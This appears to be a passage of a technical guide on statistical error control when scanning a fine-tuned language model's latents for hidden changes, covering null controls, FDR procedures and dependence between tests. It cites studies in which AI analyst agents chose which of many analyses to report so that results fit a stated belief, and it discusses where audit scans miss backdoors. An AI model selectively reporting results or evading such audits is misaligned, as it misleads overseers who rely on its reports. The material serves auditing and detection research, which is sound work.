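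To keep using edgeR and DESeq2, Yang, Zhang and Chen (2024) capped each gene's highest values at its 93rd percentile (*Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods*). This cut the average number of genes found in shuffled data by 99.8% for edgeR and 98.2% for DESeq2. It also brought edgeR close to its target FDR of 5%, but DESeq2 did less well.

The original team answered both points in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that their second experiment had been unfair to the other methods, and showed in a simulation that unnecessary normalisation could raise the Wilcoxon test's actual FDR from 3.5% to 7.9%. But the melanoma result stands, because they had shuffled every gene in that experiment, which left no real differences for normalisation to spread.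 To test the effect of outliers, they simulated data that had none and that followed the programs' assumptions. Both programs still exceeded their targets, with or without capping, so outliers can't be the whole explanation. The team suspects that the programs also misestimate how much each gene varies.

The exchange does not weaken the case against using the two programs unchecked, and Hejblum and colleagues share that concern. It also shows that a control can be faulty. An auditor could repeat the normalisation mistake by shuffling some latents but not others and then rescaling each prompt's activations to a common total. Rescaling everything first and then swapping whole prompts avoids this.

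### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without a correction for multiple testing, found places in its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same kind of result for BERT, a small language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Its authors ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and tested whether the main patterns of activation in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05.

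A correction for multiple testing would be expected to remove those correlations. It doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but no better than a random network could produce. The paper therefore proposes using random networks as the null hypothesis:

1. Choose a score for the finding, such as the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier that reads some property from the activations).
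2. Calculate the score for the trained model.
3. Randomise the model's weights B times, and repeat the whole analysis each time.
4. Calculate the p-value as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the tokens and survives a pass through random layers. The test therefore measures what training added.

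Another experiment used probes on the small model Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The researchers kept the model's learned token representations and randomised only the later layers. The token representations alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned some geography beyond what the token representations contain.

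The paper cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable latents in random networks, so a latent's clear meaning is weak evidence that training produced it.

The test works better for one summary number, such as how many latents the scan reports, than for judging each latent. For a single latent to pass a Bonferroni correction among 65,536, the auditor would need about 1.3 million random networks. A fully random network is also a poor stand-in for a fine-tuned model, which still resembles the original. A closer equivalent would be the original model with random noise added to its weights, in the same amount as fine-tuning changed them. The paper calls passing such tests a low bar.

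### Why comparing a model with its copy is too easy

*Delta-Crosscoder* includes one of the few published no-change controls for a crosscoder. The method adds a term to the training loss that makes the latents account for the difference between the two models:

‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, z contains the activations of the latents reserved for differences, and the two W matrices contain those latents' directions in each model. The authors worried that a method built to find small differences might find false ones, so they ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

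They scored each latent by dividing the length of its direction in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, so equal lengths give a score of 0.5. All the latents reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected the model's behaviour when used for steering. They conclude that the method doesn't produce false signals when nothing has changed.

The result rules out a major fault, but almost any crosscoder should pass this test. With identical models, Δ is exactly zero on every token, and the extra term is smallest when each latent's two directions are the same. The rest of the loss also favors matching directions, because both sets must reconstruct the same activations from the same z. Complete Shrinkage, which makes shared latents look chat-only, can't occur because no concept is weaker in either copy.

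A real comparison contains thousands of small differences, and the scan has to separate the important ones from the rest. In one test with a planted change, the paper gives the most extreme latent's score as 52.5, presumably a percentage (0.525 as a fraction). That is well outside the range for identical copies, but a harmless fine-tune might produce scores just as high, and the paper doesn't report scores for one.

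The paper also claims a low rate of false positives, but what it calls "method-level" false positives are false negatives. A method gets one whenever it fails to find any latent that controls the planted behaviour. Across ten models with planted changes, Delta-Crosscoder has a rate of 0%, and three earlier designs have rates of 40%, 60% and 60%. These figures measure power, and a method could score 0% while reporting thousands of unchanged latents as changed. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the earlier designs, a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents. It lists five planted models on which this design succeeded, then counts four.

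The evidence on false positives is less favourable. For each planted model, the authors tested the three highest-scoring latents, and they write that in most cases only the first had a systematic effect on behaviour. Elsewhere they describe two effective latents for some of the models. Even by this more generous account, about 13 of the 30 selected latents had no effect. Some of these may reflect real changes that don't influence the behaviour tested, so 13 in 30 isn't quite a false discovery proportion, but it is still hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method works without producing false positives.

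### Estimating the null from the scan itself

An auditor who has only one pair of models and can't train another has no fine-tuned control. Efron's empirical null is a partial substitute because it uses the bulk of the latents in the scan as the reference.

If the z-scores of unchanged latents have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of the theoretical 1, the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.9 is only 3.3 standard deviations from the centre. About 65 of the 65,336 unchanged latents in the running example will then exceed the cutoff, instead of the average of 0.05 that the correction is meant to allow.

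Deviations of this size occur in practice. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* describes a dataset in which the bulk of the z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.58. The bulk can also be too narrow, which makes the usual cutoff too strict and hides real differences. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) describes an HIV gene study in which the standard deviation was 0.75.

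*Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) explains how to estimate the null. The analyst draws a histogram of all the z-scores, fits a normal curve to its central peak, and reads off the curve's mean δ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Each z-score is then replaced by

(z − δ₀) / σ₀

When the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a latent needs an original z-score of about 7.4 to pass. The method assumes that most z-scores near zero come from unchanged latents.

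*Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) lists hidden confounders and dependence between tests among the causes of a distorted bulk. Dependence can shift and narrow the bulk. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), correlated null z-scores behave like draws from a normal distribution with a shifted centre and a variance of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Treating tokens as independent widens the bulk, and its standard deviation would be 3.3 in the example with a design effect of 10.95. An auditor who sees a bulk this wide should average over prompts, because one common σ₀ would correct persistent latents too little and short-lived ones too much.

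The estimate also depends on the method used. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) tried several methods on the same protein data, and one gave 102 discoveries while another gave 240. Some proteins in the study served as negative controls, and only the methods that used them gave p-values with roughly the right distribution. An auditor could use latents as negative controls in a model scan, given good reason to think that training had not changed them, but fine-tuning slightly changes so many latents that such a set would be hard to find.

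An empirical null can't replace a control run, because heavy fine-tuning can break its main assumption and it doesn't remove a bias confined to a minority of latents. The 650 latents from the earlier example, with z-scores around 11, lie far outside the central peak and would pass even the stricter cutoff of 7.4.

### Planted changes and missed ones

No-change controls can't show what a scan misses, because a scan that never reports anything passes all of them. To find out, the auditor needs a model with a deliberately planted change.

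*CleanScore* (2026) does this for a different kind of audit, one that looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The authors fine-tuned models on 100 randomly chosen questions mixed with background text, left out another 100, and then ran the same audit on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning changed performance on everything, often for the worse, so they measured how much more performance changed on the exposed questions than on the unexposed ones. An auditor of latents could similarly prepare two comparable behaviours, choose one at random to plant in the model, and keep the other as a control within the same model.

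*Delta-Crosscoder* found an effective latent in all ten of its planted-change models. These ten are not a random sample of the changes an auditor might face, because they come from only four kinds of training, and six of them are versions of emergent misalignment. Even with a random sample, ten successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as 74%.

Jiralerspong and Bricken could measure both misses and false discoveries because they invented the data for their test. In their design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a latent reserved for model A has no direction in model B, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. Each concept in the synthetic data was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and model B represented the concepts through a random transformation, to imitate a different architecture. A latent counted as finding a concept if the cosine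 similarity between their directions was above 0.8.

The design's advantage in finding exclusive concepts was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is usually true of real scans. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so an auditor who stops training a dictionary early will miss exclusive concepts before shared ones.

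The extra false discoveries that came with this advantage were reserved latents that either represented a shared concept or matched no concept. The latter may be easier to filter out in practice because they tend to be hard to interpret. The design makes some false discoveries almost unavoidable. In the main experiments, it reserved 6,554 latents for each model, and if an auditor compared a model with a copy of itself, every active reserved latent would be a false discovery.

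Results on real models also depended on the random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder three times to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs, but a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. If each run has a one-in-three chance of missing a latent, three independent runs will all miss it only about 4% of the time. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that the method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, which is the comparison most auditors need.

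### Why narrow planted changes are easy to find

A second paper by Minder's group, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), suggests that tests on models with planted changes make scans look better than they are. The group studied 33 such models, which they or other researchers had trained on narrow data. Some had learned a false fact from thousands of synthetic documents, and others had been trained to give bad medical advice, express a love of cats or keep a word secret.

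They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and, without using a dictionary, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, yet adding the average difference back to the model made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. They gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the two models five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the planted models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation data did so for 39%.

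They attribute this to overfitting. When every training document is about cake baking, the model can reduce its loss by always representing cake baking, even on unrelated text. Removing the average difference made the three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, as expected if the models had overfit. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

Broad training, such as ordinary chat-tuning, left few or no such traces for the method to find. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data also weakened the traces, substantially so even with one unrelated document for every ten on the planted subject. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. That mix also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well, but it affected the other two models less. A model's behaviour can therefore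 stay changed after most of the obvious traces are gone.

*Delta-Crosscoder*'s ten models come from the same four families as these 33, so its perfect recovery rate was achieved on easy targets. Minder and colleagues didn't test dictionary-based scans on the diluted models, and such scans may detect diluted changes better than an average over the first few tokens does. Until someone tests this, recovery rates from models with narrow, planted changes are best treated as upper limits for changes that developers introduce during ordinary post-training. A more realistic test would plant the same behaviour in several copies of a model, mixing in more unrelated data each time, and record how much unrelated data it takes before the scan misses the behaviour.

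### When a scan finds nothing

How informative an empty report is depends on the scan's recovery rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour, and that the scan never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds 90% of planted behaviours of that kind, an empty report lowers the probability to about 1%. If it finds 40%, the probability falls only to about 6%. Without testing the scan on planted changes, the auditor can't tell which case applies.

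The number of prompts also limits what the scan can detect. With 1,000 independent prompts, a paired test and a Bonferroni correction, the scan has 80% power for a latent whose mean shifts by about 0.18 standard deviations of its prompt-to-prompt differences. An empty report is strong evidence against 200 independent shifts of that size, because the scan would almost certainly have caught some of them. It is weaker evidence against a single shift, which the scan would miss one time in five, and provides little evidence about shifts half as large.

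The scan can also miss a change however large the sample is. The dictionary may have no latent for it, or the prompts may not include a backdoor's trigger, in which case the backdoor's latents can stay inactive in both models. Barez and colleagues make the related point that even if a feature seems absent from the original model, that model may still have representations that could steer it towards the behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports an example in which steering the original model with the latent that controlled misalignment in a fine-tuned model made the original give misaligned answers too.

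## Choosing an error rate and a correction procedure

A scan of 65,536 latents produces 65,536 p-values, and the auditor must decide how small a p-value has to be to count as a discovery. The threshold depends on how the discoveries will be used. If colleagues will check every one, a few false discoveries do little harm, so the auditor can control the false discovery rate (FDR). If the auditor plans to publish a single claim, such as that a model has learned to recognise audits, one error would invalidate the report, so the auditor should control the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false discovery.

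Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), who introduced the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, similarly reserve family-wise control for cases where one wrong result is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. For screening, as when chemists test many compounds to find a few candidate drugs, they recommend controlling the FDR, because too many false leads would burden the follow-up work. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, add that family-wise control suits searches where researchers expect only one or two real effects.

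### False alarms against misses

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a miss is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit. Suppose that missing a real change is 20 times as bad as having to investigate one latent. Then any latent with more than a one-in-20 chance of being real is worth investigating. In the running example, if the 200 changes are equally strong, this rule produces a list of about 616 latents, of which 111 are real, so the right list to investigate can be 82% false alarms.

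However, the 505 false leads would take about 1,000 hours to investigate at two hours each, and an auditor with time for 50 latents can't use a list of 616. Developers who have looked into 20 alarms and found nothing will probably look less carefully at the next one, and the 20-to-1 comparison leaves this out. The auditor may also not need to find every changed latent. If a dangerous behaviour changes ten latents and the scan has an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one.

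Both arguments are sound, and an auditor can follow both by keeping two lists. An internal worklist might have an FDR of 20% or more, depending on how many latents the team can check, while the list of claims in the published report is held to a family-wise error rate. The auditor should set both rates before seeing the results.

### Four correction procedures

Suppose there are m tests, and p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value.

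Under the Bonferroni correction, an auditor reports every latent with a p-value of at most α/m, where α is the error rate they accept, often 0.05. If nothing has changed, the expected number of false discoveries is at most m × α/m = α, and the probability of at least one can't be larger than that. Both bounds hold regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

Holm's procedure gives the same family-wise guarantee and never reports fewer latents:

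1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/m.
2. If it passes, compare the second smallest with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure and report every latent before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a level q. It finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q/m

and reports the k latents with the smallest p-values. With a cutoff of t, the auditor should expect at most m × t false discoveries, so dividing m × t by the number of latents reported gives an estimate of the false share. The procedure picks the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that it controls the FDR when the tests are independent. Correlated tests need further conditions.

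Storey's procedure also estimates π₀, the share of latents that haven't changed. The p-values of unchanged latents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of changed latents cluster near 0, so nearly all the p-values above some point λ, such as 0.5, belong to unchanged latents. The estimate is

π₀ ≈ (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) × m)

The q-value of a latent is the smallest estimated false discovery rate (FDR) at which it would be reported. If every latent with a p-value at or below t is reported, the estimated FDR is π₀ × m × t divided by the number of latents reported, where m is the number of tests and π₀ is the estimated proportion of true null hypotheses. Reporting every latent with a q-value of at most 0.05 keeps the FDR at or below 5%, provided that m is large and the dependence between tests is weak.

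For example, ten tests might give p-values of 0.0002, 0.004, 0.009, 0.013, 0.021 and five above 0.15. The table shows the threshold each p-value must fall below at a level of 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
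| 5 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | above 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.010–0.050 | 0.030–0.050 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep two latents, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. If three of the p-values are above 0.5, Storey's estimate of π₀ is 3/(0.5 × 10) = 0.6. His procedure keeps the same five, but the estimate lowers the fifth latent's q-value from 0.042 to 0.025. Ten tests are far too few to estimate π₀ well.

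### The procedures in the running example

In the running example, the test has 80% power at a threshold of 0.05. The table shows average results, assuming that the tests are independent and the changes are equally strong, first with the original prompts and then with four times as many.

| Procedure | Real changes | False discoveries | Real changes, 4× prompts | False discoveries, 4× prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
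| No correction, p < 0.05 | 160 | 3,267 | 200 | 3,267 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3 | 0.05 | 149 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 9 | 0.5 | 193 | 10 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 17 | 2 | 196 | 22 |

With the original prompts, every correction misses over 90% of the real changes. A test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 has only 1.6% power at the Bonferroni threshold. Collecting more prompts helps far more than switching to a different correction.

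Using Holm's procedure instead of Bonferroni's, or Storey's instead of Benjamini-Hochberg, makes almost no difference here. Even after 149 discoveries, Holm's threshold is only 0.2% looser than Bonferroni's. Storey's procedure adjusts for the estimated proportion of unchanged latents (π₀), which has little effect when 99.7% are unchanged. The adjustment matters more when many things have changed. Storey and Tibshirani compared 3,170 genes in two types of hereditary breast cancer and estimated that 67% didn't differ. At an FDR of 5%, their method found 160 genes that differed, while Benjamini-Hochberg found 88.

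Estimating π₀ can also make the errors from a faulty test worse. In the earlier example that treated 200,000 tokens as independent, only about 16% of the unchanged latents would have p-values above 0.5, instead of half. Storey's method would then estimate that two thirds of the dictionary had changed, and loosen its cutoff accordingly. An auditor who gets such an estimate should check the p-values.

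### How likely one latent is to be false

An FDR of 10% describes a whole list. It doesn't mean that each latent on the list has a 10% chance of being false, because the latents at the top are much safer than those near the cutoff. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a latent with a particular test statistic z hasn't changed:

local FDR = π₀ × f₀(z) / f(z)

Here f₀ describes how common each value of z is among unchanged latents, and f how common it is among all latents.

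With four times the prompts, the Benjamini-Hochberg list at 10% has about 218 latents. About 90% of them are real changes, but the last one on the list has a local FDR of about 89%, meaning it has about an 89% chance of being false. If the auditor dropped every latent that was more likely false than real, the list would lose 17 false changes and 6 real ones, leaving about 190 real and 5 false.

Storey and Tibshirani warn against the same confusion with q-values. The gene MSH2 had a q-value of 0.013 in their cancer data, but the chance that MSH2 itself was a false positive could be substantially higher, because the q-value also averages over genes with stronger evidence. An auditor deciding whether to spend a week on latent 4,012 needs that latent's local FDR. The rule to investigate any latent with at least a one-in-20 chance of being real also sets a local FDR limit of 95%.

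However, *MultipleTesting.com* notes that the local FDR is hard to estimate precisely. It depends on how many latents have a z close to one particular value, and there are few latents in the tails, where the discoveries are. The auditor should treat 89% as "probably false" and not rely on the exact figure.

### Keeping only the alarming latents

After correcting for multiple testing, auditors often keep only the latents that look relevant to safety. The FDR guarantee no longer applies to this shorter list. Suppose a harmless fine-tune changed only formatting latents, and the scan finds 196 of them plus 22 false discoveries. The false discoveries could come from anywhere in the dictionary, and two of them look alarming. If the auditor keeps only the alarming latents, both entries in the report are false, even though only about 10% of the discoveries on the original list were.

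Filtering a list of discoveries after correction can raise the share that are false. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, illustrate this with nested categories, such as a general disease and its specific forms. Researchers often keep only the most specific discoveries, which are also more likely to be false. In the paper's small example, this raises the share of false discoveries from one in six to one in three. Even shortening a Benjamini-Hochberg list to its top few entries after seeing the data compromises the false discovery rate guarantee, according to *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025).

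Benjamini and Hochberg come close to this mistake in their own paper. They reanalyse 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. Three are significant under Bonferroni and four under their procedure. The fourth is the reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095, and they write that this claim now has appropriate support. But the 5% false discovery rate applies to the four results together, and they single out the weakest. If the investigators had named deaths in advance as the trial's only outcome, the same p-value would have needed no correction.

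Family-wise error control still holds if the auditor filters the discoveries after testing, because removing entries from a list with no false discoveries can't create one. The auditor can also filter before testing. If a language model labels 2,000 latents as relevant to safety before anyone sees the scan results, the auditor can test only those, which lowers the Bonferroni cutoff for z from 4.9 to about 4.2.

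Some filters need the results, such as one that keeps a single latent from each group of near-duplicates. For these, Katsevich and colleagues propose Focused BH. For every possible cutoff t, it filters the latents that pass and estimates the false share as

m × t / (number of latents left after filtering)

Focused BH then uses the loosest p-value cutoff that keeps this estimate within the target. In the formatting example, the estimate would be 22 divided by 2, or 11, so the procedure would rule out that list and require much smaller p-values. The auditor has to choose the filter in advance.

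*Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) describes a method that lets the auditor pick any set of latents, for any reason, and gives an upper limit on how many of them haven't changed. The method tests groups of latents as well as single ones, with the null hypothesis that nothing in the group has changed. It rules out this hypothesis for a group only if the test rejects it for that group and for every larger group containing it. The limit for the chosen set is the size of the largest group inside it for which the method can't rule out the null hypothesis.

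All these limits hold together with 95% confidence, so the auditor can compare many sets before choosing one. For the ten p-values above, a standard version of the method (using the Simes test for groups) gives an upper limit of three false discoveries among the five Benjamini-Hochberg discoveries. This limit applies to this particular list, which an FDR of 5% does not, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

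### Which tests belong to the family

Every procedure depends on m, the number of tests in the family. The family should include every test the auditor would have reported if its result had been different. That covers all the layers, dictionaries, prompt sets and cutoffs the auditor tried, and any analysis the auditor abandoned because it found nothing.

Suppose an auditor runs 104 scans, one for each combination of 26 layers and four sets of prompts, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to each scan separately. If nothing has changed, every discovery is false, so any scan with a discovery has a false share of 100%. Keeping the average false share to at most 5% therefore means each scan has up to a 5% chance of producing a discovery. If the scans are independent and each has the full 5% chance, about five will produce discoveries on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.5%.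 If the auditor writes only about those scans, all the published discoveries will be false.

Putting all 6.8 million tests in one family raises the Bonferroni cutoff for z from 4.9 to 5.8, and restoring 80% power takes only about 31% more prompts. With Benjamini-Hochberg, thousands of real changes in one layer would loosen the cutoff for every layer in the family. The overall false discovery rate can then stay low even if many of the discoveries in layers with few real changes are false. An auditor who wants to make claims about each layer should therefore control the error rate within layers too.

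*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) is an example of a paper that states which tests belong to each family. For tests that follow a network through training, one family consists of the 45 pairs of classes for a single seed, layer and training step. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% gave 2,707 discoveries across all these families. A stricter correction that allows for any dependence between tests left 254, all from the first step, and the paper states which conclusions survive. The 5% guarantee applies only within each family, so it does not cover a selection of the most striking results from all of them.

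An auditor can legitimately make a family smaller by choosing latents with a rule that ignores the outcome. For example, Enkhbayar tested only 512 highly active latents. If an auditor tries several activity cutoffs and keeps the one with the most discoveries, the family includes the tests from every cutoff tried.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) measured how much results depend on analysts' choices by giving 70 teams the same brain-imaging data. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the data, which came from 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. *The Failure of Blobology*, an opinion article, gives figures showing that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the questions.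 On several questions, between a fifth and two fifths of the teams said yes, so a researcher who wanted either answer could have found a reasonable analysis to support it.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, think that people have drawn too strong a conclusion from this study. Many of the teams' brain maps were strongly correlated before the teams applied their significance thresholds. The teams mostly agreed on where activity rose and fell but disagreed about how strong the statistics were, and applying a threshold turned those differences into opposite answers. In another analysis of the same data, Taylor and colleagues found that removing one participant could cut the number of significant regions by 25%.

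A list of changed latents will be just as sensitive near its cutoff. If two auditors each report 200 latents and only 120 appear on both lists, their scores for the other 80 on each list may still be nearly identical. Publishing the estimate and test statistic for all 65,536 latents would let readers check this, and the file would be small. Readers still couldn't tell which analysis was right, since every team could have made the same error.

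### When automated agents run the search

AI agents can now run hundreds of analyses for a few dollars. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions, even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

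Reviewers rarely caught the problem. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they saw. Most of the reports were individually reasonable analyses, and the bias came from which analyses the agents tried and which one they reported.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone than Miao and colleagues did. Across 4,946 runs on three datasets, telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents that the researchers had openly encouraged to search for support backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents did. Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 models each, which may explain why a stated belief was enough to steer them.

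An auditor's agent has a similar assignment if it is told to find evidence of deception. Running a large model takes a lot of compute, but once the auditor has stored the activations, trying another layer, cutoff or subset of prompts takes very little. The agent can therefore easily run enough analyses to make a false discovery almost certain.

Adding more agents as reviewers doesn't solve this. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market fund. Written peer review by other agents left the spread of their estimates almost unchanged. Showing them the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents used plain linear regression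 in 84% and 60% of their models, while human teams used it in fewer than 10% of theirs.

Agents have an advantage over human analysts because they can log everything they try. The log shows how many tests they ran, but correcting for that number isn't quite enough. An agent chooses each analysis after seeing the previous results, so different data would have led it to different tests. It is safer to fix the set of possible analyses first and correct for all of them. Gao and Xiao's method works this way. One agent lists the possible choices, a second removes invalid ones before any estimate exists, a third runs every remaining combination, and a fourth checks the work.

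Miao and colleagues use logs differently, to calculate an m-value, which is the probability that a reasonable analysis, drawn at random from those the agents produced, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value suggests that somebody selected the result. The result can still be false when the m-value is high, because a biased dictionary could produce the same false change in every analysis.

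### Testing in stages and over time

Hierarchical testing reduces the number of tests by starting with broad questions. An auditor of a 26-layer model could proceed as follows:

1. For each layer, combine the latents' p-values into one test of whether anything in the layer changed.
2. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to the 26 layers.
3. If three layers pass, test the latents in those three layers with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% × 3/26, or about 1.2%.

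The stricter level in the third step corrects for having selected the layers. If the layers are independent, the expected value of the false discovery proportion, averaged over the selected layers, is then at most 10%. The method works best when the changes are concentrated in a few layers. The first step should test whether each layer changed by more than a minimum amount, because a test for exact equality would select almost all 26 layers, and selecting layers would bring no benefit.

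A developer who scans every new checkpoint has a different problem, because nobody knows how many tests there will eventually be. Online FDR procedures set a threshold for each test as it arrives, using only the results so far. A simple one, called LOND, divides the target q into an endless series of shares β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on that add up to q. The threshold for test i is

βᵢ × (1 + number of discoveries so far)

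Suppose the developer runs one overall test per checkpoint, sets q at 5%, and gives the i-th checkpoint a share of q proportional to 1/i². The threshold is 0.030 for the first checkpoint and 0.0076 for the second, or 0.015 if the first was a discovery. Without any discoveries, the tenth checkpoint's threshold is 0.0003. This procedure controls the FDR for independent tests however long the series is, but tests of late checkpoints have little power unless earlier ones produced discoveries. A developer who cares most about the final model before release should therefore reserve a separate share of the error rate for it from the start.

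## Accounting for features that move together

Most correction procedures assume something about how the tests relate to one another. The figures for the running example are based on treating the 65,536 tests as independent, but latents often rise and fall together. This can invalidate a procedure's guarantee, but more often the guarantee still holds on average, while results vary from scan to scan far more than the auditor expects.

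### Why latents are dependent

A dictionary often spreads one concept over several latents. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) used an SAE to compare emails that professionals wrote with and without access to ChatGPT. Three of the latents that differed responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". If a sample happens to contain that phrase unusually often, all three will look more active.

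Latents for different concepts can also fire on the same tokens. A latent for French names and one for elections will both be active in a passage about a French election, so a few such passages can shift both averages.

Competition has the opposite effect. In a TopK dictionary, only a fixed number of latents can be active on each token, so when one becomes active, it displaces another. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2022) gives the general form, a fixed number of ones placed at random among many positions, as an example of negative dependence. If every combination of active latents were equally likely, the correlation between any two of the 65,536 would be −1/65,535, which is negligible. The negative correlation can be strong between two latents for the same concept if only one of them fires on any given token.

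Corrections depend on the correlation between test statistics. When both models process the same prompts, this is the correlation between two latents' prompt-by-prompt differences. Two latents can be closely correlated within each model and still have nearly unrelated differences, so the auditor should measure the correlation on the differences. For two unchanged latents and a two-sided test, the sign of the correlation doesn't matter, so a correlation of −0.8 makes both p-values small together as often as one of +0.8.

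### When Benjamini-Hochberg holds

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR in two known cases, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). In the first, the p-values of unchanged latents are independent of each other and of all the rest. The second is positive regression dependence, which roughly means that when an unchanged latent has a larger p-value, the other p-values tend to be larger too. The formal definition covers every condition that stays true when p-values increase, such as "latents 7 and 12 both have p-values above 0.3". The probability that the condition holds, given the p-value of an unchanged latent, must never fall as that p-value rises.

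*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, a guide for researchers, shortens this condition to "positive correlation", which makes it sound easier to meet than it is. Two-sided tests can violate the condition even if every correlation is positive, and competition between latents can also violate it. A dictionary therefore can't be assumed to satisfy it.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that a stricter version of the procedure works under any dependence. It reports the k smallest p-values for the largest k with

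p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / (m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

For 65,536 tests, c is about 11.7. The same result implies that if the ordinary procedure is used with a 5% target when its conditions fail, the FDR could be at most 58%.

In the running example with four times the original prompts, the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction at 10% finds about 183 of the 200 real changes, with one or two false discoveries. Benjamini-Hochberg finds 196, with 22 false discoveries. With the original prompts, Benjamini-Yekutieli finds about 2 real changes and Benjamini-Hochberg about 17. For short lists, Benjamini-Yekutieli is worse than Bonferroni, because at the same error level its threshold is stricter up to the eleventh discovery. Bonferroni is also valid under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee.

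Chi and colleagues write that they have rarely seen the correction used, because it reduces power so much. They prove that under several kinds of negative dependence the inflation is much smaller than this worst case and doesn't grow with the number of tests. That is reassuring about competition for slots, but their theorems don't cover the mix of positive and negative dependence in a real dictionary.

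### A controlled average and uncontrolled scans

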